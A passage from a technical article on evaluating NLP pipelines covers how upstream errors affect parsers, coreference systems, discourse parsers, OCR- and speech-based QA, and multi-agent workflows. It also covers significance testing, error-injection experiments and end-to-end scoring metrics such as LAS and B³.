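Jackknifing does not always help. Agić and Schluter also tested parsers that learn from one language and are applied to another. Training on poor tags lowered the average from 49.4 to 48.3 when the parser learned from several languages, and made almost no difference when it learned from the single best language. They also cite an earlier study of Chinese in which jackknifing improved one parser and harmed another. For a fair comparison, a paper should state what tags each system trained on, and an organizer who supplies predicted test input should also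 supply predicted training input.

### Coreference resolution on shared parses

The Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) holds yearly shared tasks, in which teams build systems for the same problem and the organizers score them on the same data. *CoNLL-2012 Shared Task* (Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues, 2012) describes one on coreference resolution in English, Chinese and Arabic. Every team received the same automatic parses and word senses, along with automatic semantic roles for English and Chinese and automatic named entities for English. The organizers produced the parses for the training data by cross-validation.

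The teams still had to find the mentions themselves, so the official scores reflect both mention detection and linking. In additional runs, the organizers replaced some of the predicted input with gold annotations. One run supplied the boundaries of every possible mention, including phrases that corefer with nothing. Another supplied only the mentions that belong to a chain. Nine English systems took part in both. The scores are averages of three coreference metrics, and each system is named after its team's contact person.

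| System | Own mentions | Gold boundaries | Gold mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes | 63.37 | 63.16 | 69.35 |
| Björkelund | 61.24 | 60.75 | 68.20 |
| Chang | 60.18 | 60.89 | 77.22 |
| Chen | 59.69 | 60.33 | 70.46 |
| Stamborg | 59.36 | 57.35 | 68.66 |
| Yuan | 58.68 | 59.50 | 69.88 |
| Xu | 57.49 | 56.47 | 63.46 |
| Zhekova | 48.70 | 49.30 | 59.06 |
| Li | 45.85 | 43.04 | 51.40 |

With gold mentions, Fernandes drops from first place to fourth and Chang rises from third to first, almost seven points ahead of the next system. Eight of the 36 pairs of systems change order, compared with one of 28 in Chinese.

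Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Chang's method of linking mentions is significantly better than the others. They may be right, but the gold mentions also contained part of the answer, because the annotators had marked only mentions that corefer with at least one other, as in the older MUC data. Chang's and Fernandes's systems kept every mention they were given, probably because they had to link each one to something. Björkelund's system discarded 24% of them, although all were correct. The organizers suggest that such losses came from a final step that deletes unlinked mentions, which makes sense when a system finds its own mentions but is harmful when it receives gold ones. The gold-mention ranking therefore partly reflects which teams had adapted their systems to the new input. This can't explain Chang's whole lead, however, since Fernandes's system also kept every mention and scored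 almost eight points lower.

Gold boundaries lowered the scores of five of the nine systems. When the parser had missed a phrase, the gold boundaries supplied its position but not its grammatical structure, which the systems had to infer. In Chinese, where the parser was worse at finding noun phrases, gold boundaries raised most systems' scores, Chen's by more than six points.

Gold parses made little difference in English. The five systems that tried them on the test set gained between 0.2 and 1.8 points and stayed in the same order. Björkelund's team also varied the parses in the training data:

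| Training parses | Predicted test parses | Gold test parses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 61.24 | 62.23 |
| Gold | 60.36 | 61.71 |

Training on gold parses lowered the score by 0.9 points on predicted test parses, as expected from a mismatch between training and test input. But it also lowered the score by 0.5 points on gold test parses, where there was no mismatch. The organizers consider the 0.5-point difference probably not significant, and the 0.9-point difference is not much larger. Training mismatch seems to matter little for a component that depends only loosely on its input.

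The official scores were later found to be too high because the scoring program was faulty. It had a bug and treated mentions missing from either the gold list or the system's output in a questionable way. *Scoring Coreference Partitions of Predicted Mentions* (Pradhan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced a replacement, which lowered Fernandes's score to 60.7 and Chang's to 56.1 but hardly changed the overall ranking. The paper did not rescore the runs with gold mentions. The new program should not change Chang's and Fernandes's scores in those runs, because their mentions matched the gold list perfectly. Chang's gain from gold mentions is therefore probably about 21 points rather than 17.

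### Discourse parsing and the problem with clean items

In the sentence "Norvex cut jobs because sales fell", the connective "because" joins two clauses and marks a causal relation between them. Discourse parsers find such relations, which can also hold between sentences without a connective. A parser has to find the connective, if there is one, then the two related stretches of text, called arguments, and finally the type of relation, called its sense. Xue, Ng and colleagues (2015), in *The CoNLL-2015 Shared Task on Shallow Discourse Parsing*, describe the first competition on this problem.

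*CoNLL 2016 Shared Task on Multilingual Shallow Discourse Parsing* (Xue, Ng and colleagues, 2016) describes the follow-up a year later, which had two tracks. In the main track, systems started from the text and a shared set of automatic parses, and a relation counted only if both arguments and the sense were right. In the other, systems received gold connectives and arguments and predicted only the sense. The organizers added this second track partly because a full system takes a lot of work to build, and partly for teams that wanted to test sense prediction without errors from argument extraction.

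The last column below uses main-track results to show, for four of the English systems on the main test set, the share of relations with correct arguments that also have the correct sense. It divides the score for complete relations by the score for arguments. This share may not give the same information as a test in which every system receives the same input.

| Team | Arguments (F1) | Complete relations (F1) | Right sense, given right arguments |
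|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo-Potsdam-Teesside | 48.24 | 27.77 | 58% |
| East China Normal University | 47.43 | 25.99 | 55% |
| Trento (Stepanov) | 50.60 | 25.10 | 50% |
| Soochow (Li) | 36.19 | 24.31 | 67% |

Soochow scores by far the highest on this measure, but its 67% may come from an easier set of relations rather than a better sense classifier. Its precision and recall imply that it returned only about two thirds as many relations as the annotators marked. It found connectives about as well as the winner did, so the relations it left out were probably mostly those without a connective. The organizers point out that the senses of these relations are much harder to predict.

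This bias affects any comparison on clean items (those whose input was correct) between systems with different upstream components. The same filtering effect made Rayner and colleagues' analyzer look 5.5 points better with a real speech recognizer than with a perfect one. Here, each system's upstream component determines which of its items are clean, so the system with the worse upstream component can seem to have the better classifier.

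Scoring the systems only on items that were clean for all of them removes this bias. But those items are easier than the full test set, and fewer remain with every system added. This method also leaves out false inputs, such as triggers for events that never happened, because no gold item corresponds to them. If the systems can be rerun, it is better to give them all the same input. The gold track at CoNLL 2016 did this by giving every sense classifier the same relations, including the hard ones.

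Even gold arguments depend partly on the annotator's judgment. For the English test set that both competitions used, one annotator marked the relations and another reviewed them, and they agreed on both arguments 90.7% of the time. Annotators working independently might have agreed less often.

Giving every system the same input also doesn't guarantee that the ranking will be the same across test sets. Oslo-Potsdam-Teesside won on the main English test set, which is news written by amateurs, but came fifth on a second test set from the *Wall Street Journal*. East China Normal University came second on the main set and first on the *Wall Street Journal* set. In Chinese, the five systems ranked in the same order on both test sets.

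The organizers also tried a more lenient rule that accepts arguments with roughly the right boundaries. The winner's score rose from 27.77 to 44.20, and the organizers take this as a sign that error propagation is serious. This is weak evidence, because the strict rule counts a relation as wrong whenever an argument is wrong, even if the sense classifier was unaffected. Comparing each classifier's results on gold and predicted arguments would measure propagation more directly.

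### Testing whether a difference is real

Ordinary significance tests assume that errors are independent, which is often false in a pipeline. One missed trigger can cause an extractor to miss four arguments, and a test that treats these as four independent failures will understate the uncertainty in its results.

A standard formula shows by how much. If each document contains *m* items and the correlation between the results of two items in the same document is ρ, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

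1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 500 arguments spread evenly over 50 documents and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The test set then provides only about as much information as 180 independent arguments.

The solution is to resample whole documents, which keeps errors with a common cause together:

1. Run both systems on the same saved input, and record each one's true positives, false positives and false negatives for every document.
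2. Draw documents at random until there are as many as in the test set, allowing the same document to come up more than once.
3. Add up the counts for the drawn documents, compute F1 for each system and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is a confidence interval for the true difference.

If errors can spread from one document to another, as when a system links the same person across several news stories, the evaluator should resample groups of related documents instead.

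Both systems are scored on the same documents in each draw, so the test is paired. Pairing matters a great deal when the input is shared, because a document with bad input tends to lower both scores. Suppose each system's score has a standard error of 2 points and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is √(4 + 4 − 2 × 0.8 × 4), or about 1.3 points. Ignoring the pairing would give 2.8 points. D1's 3-point lead over D2 on U1 would be significant with the first standard error but not with the second.

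Resampling documents does not account for chance in the training of the upstream component. Training it again with a different random seed would produce somewhat different errors, which might favor the other downstream system. To draw conclusions about a type of upstream component rather than one saved output, the evaluator has to train the component several times, save the output from each run, and test both downstream systems on every saved output.

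Suppose D1's lead over five such runs is 3, 1, 4, −1 and 3 points. The average is 2, with a standard deviation of 2. The 95% confidence interval, using the *t* distribution for five values, runs from about −0.5 to 4.5, so the evidence for D1 is inconclusive. An evaluator who had stopped after the first run would have reported a 3-point lead, and a larger test set would not have shown the variation between runs. Training downstream components produces similar variation, so they need several runs too.

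Showing a reversal like the one in the invented grid takes more evidence than showing a single lead. The evaluator can compute D1's lead on U1 minus its lead on U2 (7 points in the grid) in every resample. If the confidence interval for this difference excludes zero, the choice of upstream component affects the size of the lead. The evaluator can conclude that the ranking reverses only if D1's lead on U1 and D2's lead on U2 are also each significant.

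## Experiments that inject errors in known amounts

With a saved file of upstream output, an evaluator can test a downstream component at only one level of input quality. To find out how the score changes as the input gets worse, the evaluator can start from correct input, add errors of a chosen kind at several rates while keeping everything else fixed, and plot the downstream score against the quality of the input. The slope of this curve is the component's sensitivity, the number of points it loses for each additional percentage point of input error.

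### Equal scores on gold input, different slopes

In this invented example, three extractors receive triggers that an evaluator has damaged at random. Extractor A still gets 10% of the damaged items right, B gets 50% and C gets none.

| Items with damaged input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (gold) | 80 | 80 | 84 |
| 10% | 73 | 77 | 75.6 |
| 20% | 66 | 74 | 67.2 |
| 30% | 59 | 71 | 58.8 |

Extractors A and B tie on gold input, but B leads by 8 points when 20% of the triggers are wrong, because A loses 0.7 points for each percentage point of wrong triggers and B loses only 0.3. C is the best extractor on gold input, 4 points ahead of B, but it loses 0.84 points per percentage point. B therefore overtakes C once the error rate passes 7.4% (4 divided by 0.54, the difference in slopes), a rate that many real detectors exceed.

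The curves are straight lines because the damage is random. If *g* is the gold-input score, *s* the score on damaged items and *e* the share of items damaged, then

Score = *g* − *e*(*g* − *s*)

This formula is the same as the earlier one for the input gap, but random damage affects easy and difficult items alike instead of mostly difficult ones. Shared difficulty therefore can't explain the loss, so the evaluator can conclude that the damage caused it.

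The same property makes randomly injected errors a poor predictor of how much real errors will lower performance. For the Swedish translation system, they would have predicted a loss of 17.8 points, when the actual loss was 13.5.

### Taggers stopped before they finished learning

Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2020), in *On the Frailty of Universal POS Tags for Neural UD Parsers*, measured how the accuracy of part-of-speech tags affects parsing. They trained taggers in the normal way and saved a copy each time the accuracy reached a chosen level, from 60% up to the best the tagger could do. A tagger learns the easy patterns first, so a half-trained one fails systematically on the rest. They chose this method over adding random errors to correct tags because they judged it closer to the behavior of a real tagger whose accuracy stopped improving at that level.

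The experiments tested two parsers on nine treebanks (collections of sentences with hand-checked parses) in Ancient Greek, Chinese, English, Finnish, Hebrew, Russian, Tamil, Uyghur and Wolof. Biaffine scores possible links between words and picks the best structure, while UUParser builds the structure through a series of actions. Each parser had three versions, trained with gold tags, predicted tags or no tags.

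The parsers trained on gold tags did better as the test tags improved, and UUParser was the more sensitive of the two. The parsers trained on predicted tags hardly changed across the whole range. Each of these had learned from the same tagger that supplied its test input, so it had presumably learned how far to trust the tags. (This second curve doesn't measure sensitivity in the strict sense, because every point on it is a different parser.)

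Parsers given predicted tags almost never did better than parsers given no tags. The main exception was UUParser on Tamil, the smallest treebank. A second experiment varied how much information the parsers could take from the spelling of words. On average, predicted tags still did worse than no tags at every setting.

Gold tags, however, helped both parsers a lot, more than expected from the trend at lower tagging accuracies. Either parsing accuracy starts to rise faster somewhere above 93% tagging accuracy, where the researchers had no taggers for these languages, or it jumps only when the tags are perfect. To find out which, they turned to four treebanks on which taggers do exceptionally well. The table shows the labeled attachment score, the share of words linked to the right word with the right relation.

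| Treebank | Tag accuracy | Biaffine, no tags | Biaffine, predicted tags | UUParser, no tags | UUParser, predicted tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 98.26 | 90.33 | 89.57 | 87.92 | 88.03 |
| Japanese | 97.69 | 93.54 | 93.66 | 92.74 | 92.94 |
| Polish | 97.52 | 90.94 | 89.97 | 85.60 | 85.57 |
| Latin | 97.46 | 88.74 | 88.47 | 84.25 | 83.99 |

Even at 98% accuracy, the tags raise the score by at most 0.2 points and often lower it. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez infer that most of the benefit of gold tags comes from the last two or three percentage points of accuracy. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since they report no gold-tag scores for these four treebanks.

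Their explanation is that a modern parser can infer the easy tags without a tagger, so a tagger can help only with words that are also difficult for taggers. In a follow-up, *What Taggers Fail to Learn, Parsers Need the Most*, Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2021) hid tags according to the errors taggers made, to separate the value of the easy tags from that of the hard ones.

Leakage from the gold tags may also contribute. Taggers often label adverbs such as "better" and "more" as adjectives. "Better" is an adjective when it describes a noun and an adverb when it modifies a verb, so its gold tag reveals part of the parse. A tagger could supply that information only by working out part of the parse itself.

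On either explanation, a result on gold input is a poor guide to performance on very good predicted input. Someone who saw only the gold-tag scores would expect a 98% accurate tagger to give nearly all of the gain, but it gave almost none. The parsers are no longer state of the art, but the same mistake is possible with any component that can partly reconstruct its own input.

### Where the injected errors come from

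Random edits are the easiest way to create errors, and the evaluator can set their rate exactly, but the errors are often too obvious. Randomly changing letters usually produces a non-word, which a language model may correct as a typo. Speech recognizers, however, tend to produce real words. In one of the experiments below, a recognizer turned the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" into "Honourable Peter Vijay", and nothing in the transcript shows that this is wrong.

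Some researchers now ask a language model to write the errors. These errors read naturally, but researchers usually tell the model to change an important name, date or number. The average planted error may therefore do more damage than the average real one, because many real errors affect words that don't matter.

A confusion table records how often a real system gives each wrong label in place of each right one. An evaluator can draw errors in those proportions to get a realistic mix of error types. But this method applies the same error rates to all words with the same label. The taggers in the parsing study labeled about 5.8% of adverbs as adjectives, and a table would apply this rate to both "quickly" and "better", though only "better" is ambiguous.

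A weakened system makes errors on the items that are difficult for it. An evaluator can weaken a system by stopping its training early, as above, or can degrade the audio or image input to a good system. But a weak system also makes elementary mistakes that a strong one doesn't, so its errors at 80% accuracy are a poor guide to the few that remain at 98%.

The last option is to take real output and sort it by quality. All the errors are genuine, but the evaluator can't control them. Sorting by item brings back the problem of shared difficulty, because the items with the worst input are probably also the most difficult. Sorting by system avoids this because every system processes the same items, but two systems with the same error rate can make quite different errors.

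### Scanned documents

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses several of these sources in a benchmark that measures how text-recognition errors affect a retrieval pipeline. The benchmark has 8,561 page images and 8,498 questions.

To create content errors, the researchers distorted the page images with effects such as blur, creases and shadows, then ran three real OCR systems on them. One annotator adjusted the distortions until another, who didn't know what had been done, could no longer tell the altered pages from naturally damaged ones. To create formatting errors, the researchers applied rules to the correct text, such as adding bold markers or stray table lines. They matched the number of changes to real output, averaging 38 to 56 changes compared with 35 to 63 for three real systems.

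Damage was measured as the share of questions whose supporting passage had changed noticeably. When content errors affected more than 60% of questions, most search methods and language models lost nearly half their performance. Formatting errors did much less harm, with maximum losses of 12.7% for a search method and 9.1% for a language model, both on questions about tables, formulas and charts.

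The rules missed at least one kind of formatting that matters, however. The researchers also ran two language models on the output of real OCR systems:

| Source of text | Edit distance from correct text | Qwen2-7B (F1) | Llama-3.1-8B (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 0 | 36.2 | 35.9 |
| Azure | 0.17 | 33.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.18 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| MinerU | 0.24 | 30.5 | 28.5 |

The two models score almost the same on correct text but almost 10 points apart on Azure's output, which is the closest to the correct text. Azure's output is the best input for one model and the worst for the other. After a manual check, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Azure's formatting tags had confused Llama. If so, Llama lost a third of its score because of a kind of error that the rules did not include, even though the number of injected changes was realistic.

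The table also shows that not every measure of input quality is suitable for the horizontal axis. Edit distance counts the characters that have to change, so a stray tag and a wrong digit can count the same. In the main experiments, an OCR system with an edit distance of 0.27 led to an overall score of 24.6, while one with a slightly larger distance of 0.28 led to a better score of 29.5.

A newer benchmark confirms this with stronger models. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) ran the output of ten OCR systems through one fixed retrieval pipeline, with GPT-5 writing the answers. The 570 documents include eleven difficult types, five of which appear here.

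| Document type | OCR accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Varied fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Meaningful formatting | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Tables split across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Very wide pages | 28.1% | 49.1% |

Watermarked pages and pages with meaningful formatting have similar OCR accuracy, but their answer accuracy differs by 37 points. In one contract, for example, someone had crossed out "ninety (90)" days and written "sixty (60)". The OCR system read every character correctly but dropped the crossing-out, so the language model received "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and attributed the two numbers to a drafting error.

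The comparison between types is not entirely fair, because the questions differ. GPT-5 wrote the questions for most types, but people wrote the questions for the formatting documents and asked specifically about features such as underlined or red text. Questions about the other content of those pages would probably have shown a much smaller loss.

### Speech recognition

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, give an unusually complete set of sensitivity curves. They converted 1,500 written Korean questions to synthetic speech, added background noise at seven levels, and transcribed the audio with Whisper, a speech recognizer. Four language models then answered each question using its transcript and a passage of clean text. The table gives the models' F1 scores at some of the noise levels.

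| Characters wrong in the transcript | Qwen2.5-7B | SOLAR-10.7B | Qwen2.5-32B | EXAONE-3.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original question) | 81.9 | 66.3 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| 3.2% (no added noise) | 81.3 | 65.2 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| 6.9% | 79.5 | 63.6 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| 11.4% | 76.1 | 62.3 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| 25.8% | 66.6 | 55.6 | 71.0 | 71.8 |
| 49.8% | 51.8 | 46.9 | 58.0 | 58.6 |

These curves have the opposite shape to the one for tags, where removing the last few errors helped the most. Each of the first 3.2 percentage points of error lowered Qwen2.5-7B's F1 by only 0.2 points, while each one between 11.4% and 25.8% lowered it by about 0.7. There seems to be no standard shape that an evaluator could assume instead of measuring the curve.

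SOLAR's score falls least, by 19 points from its highest to its lowest, compared with 30 for Qwen2.5-7B. It still isn't the better choice, because it scores lower at every error level. It also started with a lower score, so it had fewer points to lose. At the highest error rate, the four models keep between 63% and 71% of their gold-input scores, so their relative losses are closer together. Jung and Choi conclude that the loss comes mainly from information missing in the transcript, which a stronger language model can't restore. Telling the models that the question might contain transcription errors did not help reliably, and it lowered SOLAR's average F1 on noisy input by 3.7 points.

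They also tested a model that listens to the audio directly and is built on a language model similar to Qwen2.5-7B. At the highest noise level it scored 63.0, against 51.8 for the pipeline. Avoiding transcription errors can't explain all of this lead, because the audio model was already 3.7 points ahead without added noise. It even beat the pipeline's score on the original written questions.

The difference between absolute and relative loss matters more in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (Bao, 2026), which used synthetic voices with four English accents to ask questions whose answers require several documents. The study compared a simple search against two additions to it: a graph that links documents through the people and things they mention (HippoRAG2), and a loop in which the language model issues new searches as it reasons (IRCoT). The table shows F1 on HotpotQA.

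| Method | Written question | US voice (9.4% of words wrong) | Nigerian voice (14.5% wrong) | Share kept, Nigerian voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search | 61.7 | 57.4 | 51.3 | 83% |
| With loop | 63.8 | 59.4 | 52.3 | 82% |
| With graph | 71.1 | 67.0 | 59.5 | 84% |
| With both | 73.0 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 81% |

The method with both additions leads on written questions, but with the Nigerian voice it falls only 0.7 points behind the graph alone. This reversal is like the one in the invented example, but it didn't happen on the other two question sets.

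Bao argues that the additions amplify speech errors, because the method with both additions loses 36% to 67% more than the simple search. This is correct in absolute terms, but most of the apparent amplification arises because the method with both additions starts from a much higher score and so has more right answers to lose. The share of its score that it keeps is only one to four percentage points lower than the simple search's on the three sets. For someone choosing a system, the method with both additions remains far better than the simple search at every error rate tested.

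Bao checked the realism of the synthetic speech in two ways. First, Whisper got 28.9% of words wrong on 500 recordings of real Nigerian speakers, compared with 17.1% for the synthetic voice on the most affected question set. The comparison is rough because the recordings contained general speech rather than questions, but the synthetic voice does not seem to exaggerate the problem. Second, Bao replaced Whisper with another recognizer, which made 64% more word errors on the same audio. The largest loss grew by only about 10%, from 19.5 to 21.4 points.

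Word error rate is evidently a poor choice for the horizontal axis too, because it counts a wrong "the" the same as a wrong name. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (Pulikodan, K and colleagues, 2025) studies which recognition errors language models can correct and proposes a different measure for recognizers whose output goes to a language model.

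### Predicting a whole workflow from its parts

An evaluator who knows how sensitive each component is should be able to predict how an error will travel through the whole system. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to do this for groups of language-model agents that pass messages to one another, using a method called REPA.

They run each question twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1, on four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to sources, and irrelevance. Two equations describe each agent:

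x_in = A f + error

x_out = M x_in + error

Here *f* lists the changes that reach the agent from the planted error and from earlier agents' messages. The matrix A describes how these combine into a change in the agent's input. The matrix M is the agent's sensitivity, meaning how much of that change passes into its output, with a separate number for each pair of error kinds. The researchers estimate both matrices by ridge regression, a form of line fitting that discourages large coefficients, and allow no negative values.

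In a simplified case with one kind of error, suppose a planted error changes the first agent's input by 0.5 and the agent passes on 80% of any change, so its output changes by 0.4. If 90% of that change (0.36) reaches the second agent's input and the second agent passes on half, the final output changes by 0.18. If the planted error also reaches the second agent directly, with a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the change in that agent's input. The input then changes by 0.51 and the final output by about 0.26.

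For a whole workflow, the prediction is

ŷ = C (I + W + W² + … + W^L) M B z

where *z* is the measured change at the point where the error enters, B describes where it enters, and M now contains all the agents' sensitivities. W carries changes from each agent to the next, so W² covers routes with two links, and so on up to the longest route, *L*. C selects the final output. After the fitting, the method needs only *z* and the layout of the workflow, not the intermediate messages.

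Yu and colleagues tested this on six workflows with three Qwen models. They ranked the experimental conditions by predicted and by actual change in the final output, and the rank correlation averaged 0.84. A direct regression from the planted error to the final output, which ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47.

Part of that advantage may come from information that the regression lacked. The researchers fitted it to all placements of the error together, whereas REPA takes into account whether the error went to one agent or to everyone. Errors given to every agent that received the shared input lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 points, while errors given to a single agent lowered it by about 2 to 4. A regression fitted separately for each placement would have been a fairer baseline.

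REPA is much worse at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. The researchers also built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark with 150 questions in each of ten settings, including DNA, the Roman Empire and three existing question sets. Across these settings, the rank correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93 and the average errors between 0.02 and 0.49. On photosynthesis, the ranking was good (0.82), but the predicted sizes were off by 0.39 on average.

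The straight-line assumption may be one reason. When three agents vote, the result changes only once two votes are wrong, which a straight line can't describe. The scores also come from a language model that was given information about the planted error and told not to use it as evidence. They measure how much an answer changed, not whether it became wrong. REPA therefore looks useful for finding the more vulnerable of two workflows, but not for estimating how many answers an error will make wrong.

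The ranking is useful because workflows with similar accuracy on clean input can differ widely when the input contains an error. With one of the Qwen models, a workflow in which the agents form a mesh scored 0.38 on clean input, and one with rounds of feedback scored 0.34. When the shared input contained a factual error, the mesh workflow fell to 0.08 and the feedback workflow to 0.28.

### Degraded evidence in a three-stage pipeline

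Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, varied the kind of damage to the evidence rather than the amount. The study prepared four versions of the evidence for each of 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies: clean, compressed with loss of detail, with parts missing, and with conflicting information added. The language model GLM-5.2 then processed every version in three stages. It made a decision, audited that decision, and handled escalation, which was meant to recover from any problem.

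At each stage, the study recorded whether the output had the required format, which a program can check, and whether the stage had succeeded.

| Evidence | Valid format (decision / audit / escalation) | Success (decision / audit / escalation) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% / 52% / 42% | 51% / 52% / 42% |
| Compressed | 85% / 80% / 72% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Parts missing | 58% / 68% / 53% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
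| Conflicting | 79% / 88% / 63% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

A team that monitored only the format would have thought that the pipeline worked better on damaged evidence. Valid output rose partly because it started low, with about half of the clean outputs malformed, and the rise for missing parts is within the margin of error. But the format check clearly did not detect the damage.

The audit stage reported a problem in all 141 of its correctly formatted outputs on damaged evidence, but the escalation stage recovered in none of its 112.

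These zeros mostly show that the model noticed the damage to the evidence. A stage counted as successful only if its output was well formed and the model itself had judged the case valid. Among well-formed outputs, the model judged every case valid when the evidence was clean and none valid when it was damaged. Declining to endorse a decision based on incomplete records may be what a careful reviewer should do, but this rule counts it as a failure. No person checked the model's judgments.

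Rahman distinguishes detecting an error from recovering from it, and notes that recovery may require evidence or authority that a monitoring stage doesn't have. Bu and colleagues' experiment on arithmetic problems is consistent with this, since later stages recovered mainly when they could see the original problem. A fairer test of escalation would let the monitoring stage retrieve the missing records, and would count a justified refusal to decide separately from a wrong decision.

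## Scoring whole systems end to end

People who use a pipeline see only its final output, so an evaluator also has to run the whole system from raw text and score the result. A parser given gold words returns one answer per word, and the evaluator only has to count the correct ones. But a system that finds its own words or mentions may return 95 units where the annotators marked 100, and some of those 95 won't match any of the annotators' units. The evaluator must first decide which units correspond and how to treat the rest, and these decisions can change the scores a great deal.

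### Parsers that start from raw text

*CoNLL 2018 Shared Task* (Zeman, Hajič and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which 25 teams parsed raw text in 57 languages. The systems had to split the text into sentences and words themselves, and the organizers tested them on 82 treebanks. The scoring method is still a good model, though the parsers are now old.

Splitting a text into tokens changes only the spaces, so all other characters are the same in the system's output and the gold annotation. The scoring program therefore matches a system word to a gold word if the two cover exactly the same characters. Contractions need an extra step. German "zum", for example, stands for "zu" and "dem", whose letters don't add up to "zum". In such places the program compares the two lists of words and matches the longest series that occurs in both in the same order.

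A relation is correct only if both of its words match gold words and the link and its label are right. The labeled attachment score (LAS) then becomes an F1, based on:

- Precision = correct relations / words in the system's output
- Recall = correct relations / words in the gold annotation

With gold words the two denominators are equal, and LAS is again the share of words with the right link and label.

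In the sentence "Investors wanna sell Norvex shares", the annotators might split "wanna" into "wan" and "na" (for "want" and "to") while the system leaves it whole.

| Gold word | Gold link | System's link | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | to "wan" | to "wanna" | no |
| wan | root of the sentence | "wanna" is the root | no |
| na | to "sell" | none | no |
| sell | to "wan" | to "wanna" | no |
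| Norvex | to "shares" | to "shares" | yes |
| shares | to "sell" | to "sell" | yes |

The system gets two relations right, with five words in its output and six in the gold annotation, so precision is 0.40 (2/5), recall is 0.33 (2/6) and LAS is 0.36. The system's analysis is sensible, but a single tokenization error makes it miss four of the six gold relations. "Wan" and "na" have no match, and "Investors" and "sell" attach to a word that has no match. The same error on a word with nothing attached to it would have affected fewer relations.

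The winning system, HIT-SCIR, had an average LAS of 75.8, compared with 65.8 for the organizers' baseline. Most systems had a word F1 of about 97, and Zeman and colleagues write that the effect of segmentation on the overall parsing scores is hard to prove. The effect is easier to see in languages where spaces don't reliably separate words. The best word F1 and the best LAS in each row below may come from different systems.

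| Test set | Word F1, best | Word F1, average | LAS, best | LAS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 93.5 | 81.7 | 55.2 | 40.4 |
| Japanese, 1868–1926 | 75.7 | 59.4 | 28.3 | 18.9 |
| Thai | 69.9 | 17.2 | 13.7 | 1.4 |

On Vietnamese, HIT-SCIR scored 6 points higher than any other system on word segmentation and 7 to 8 points higher on parsing. A rough calculation suggests that segmentation could account for most of the parsing lead. A relation can be correct only if both of its words are matched, so if mismatches fall at random, the share of relations that a parser can still get right is about the square of the word score. That share is 0.874 for HIT-SCIR, with a word score of 0.935, and 0.766 for the next best system, with a word score of 0.875. With the poorer segmentation, HIT-SCIR's LAS would therefore fall from 55.2 to about 48. Confirming this would require running HIT-SCIR's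 parser on the other system's words.

Segmentation doesn't explain the ranking in general. Uppsala had the best word score but came seventh in LAS. ICS PAS and BOUN both used the baseline's segmentation but scored 73.0 and 63.5 LAS, so the difference arose in the later stages.

The average also covers very different test sets. Stanford's parser ranked eighth over all 82 treebanks but second on the 61 with plenty of training data. CUNI x-ling ranked 20th overall but first on nine languages with little or no training data, including Faroese.

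Scores on three of those languages (Buryat, Kurmanji and Upper Sorbian) had been higher in the 2017 competition. Zeman and colleagues attribute this to the words and tags that the organizers supplied that year, which came from models trained on the test data itself, using cross-validation. The organizers dropped this practice the next year because it was unrealistic.

### Mentions without a counterpart

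Matching is harder in coreference resolution, because a system may return phrases that the annotators never marked and miss others that they did. The B³ score compares the chain in which the system put a mention (*R*) with the mention's gold chain (*K*):

- Precision of a mention = mentions in both *R* and *K* / mentions in *R*
- Recall of a mention = mentions in both *R* and *K* / mentions in *K*

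B³ then averages each of these over all mentions. As Stoyanov and colleagues point out, this presumes that the system and the annotators grouped the same mentions. A mention that only one side has belongs to no chain on the other side, and researchers have dealt with such unmatched mentions in at least five ways:

- Discard them on both sides.
- B³0, proposed by Stoyanov and colleagues, discards the system's unmatched mentions but gives each missed gold mention a recall of zero.
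- B³all, also theirs, keeps them all. An unmatched system mention gets a precision of 1/(size of its chain), and a missed gold mention gets a recall of 1/(size of its chain).
- B³sys, which Cai and Strube (2010), in *Evaluation Metrics For End-to-End Coreference Resolution Systems*, proposed, adds each missed gold mention to the system's output as a chain of its own. It deletes the system's unmatched mentions if the system left them unlinked. If the system linked them to something, they count as errors in precision.
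- The unmodified formula gives every unmatched mention a score of zero, because its chain has no overlap with anything. Pradhan and colleagues returned to this rule in their 2014 scoring program.

Suppose the gold annotation has one chain, {a, b, c}. The table gives the B³ F1 for three outputs.

| Rule | {a, b, d} | {a, b, d, e} | {a, b, d}, {i}, {j}, {k} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
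| B³0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| B³all | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| B³sys | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Unmodified | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The second output should score lower than the first because it has one more wrong link. It doesn't under the first two rules, so a system can link stray phrases to real mentions without penalty. Discarding unmatched mentions also rewards a system for returning only its highest-confidence mentions.

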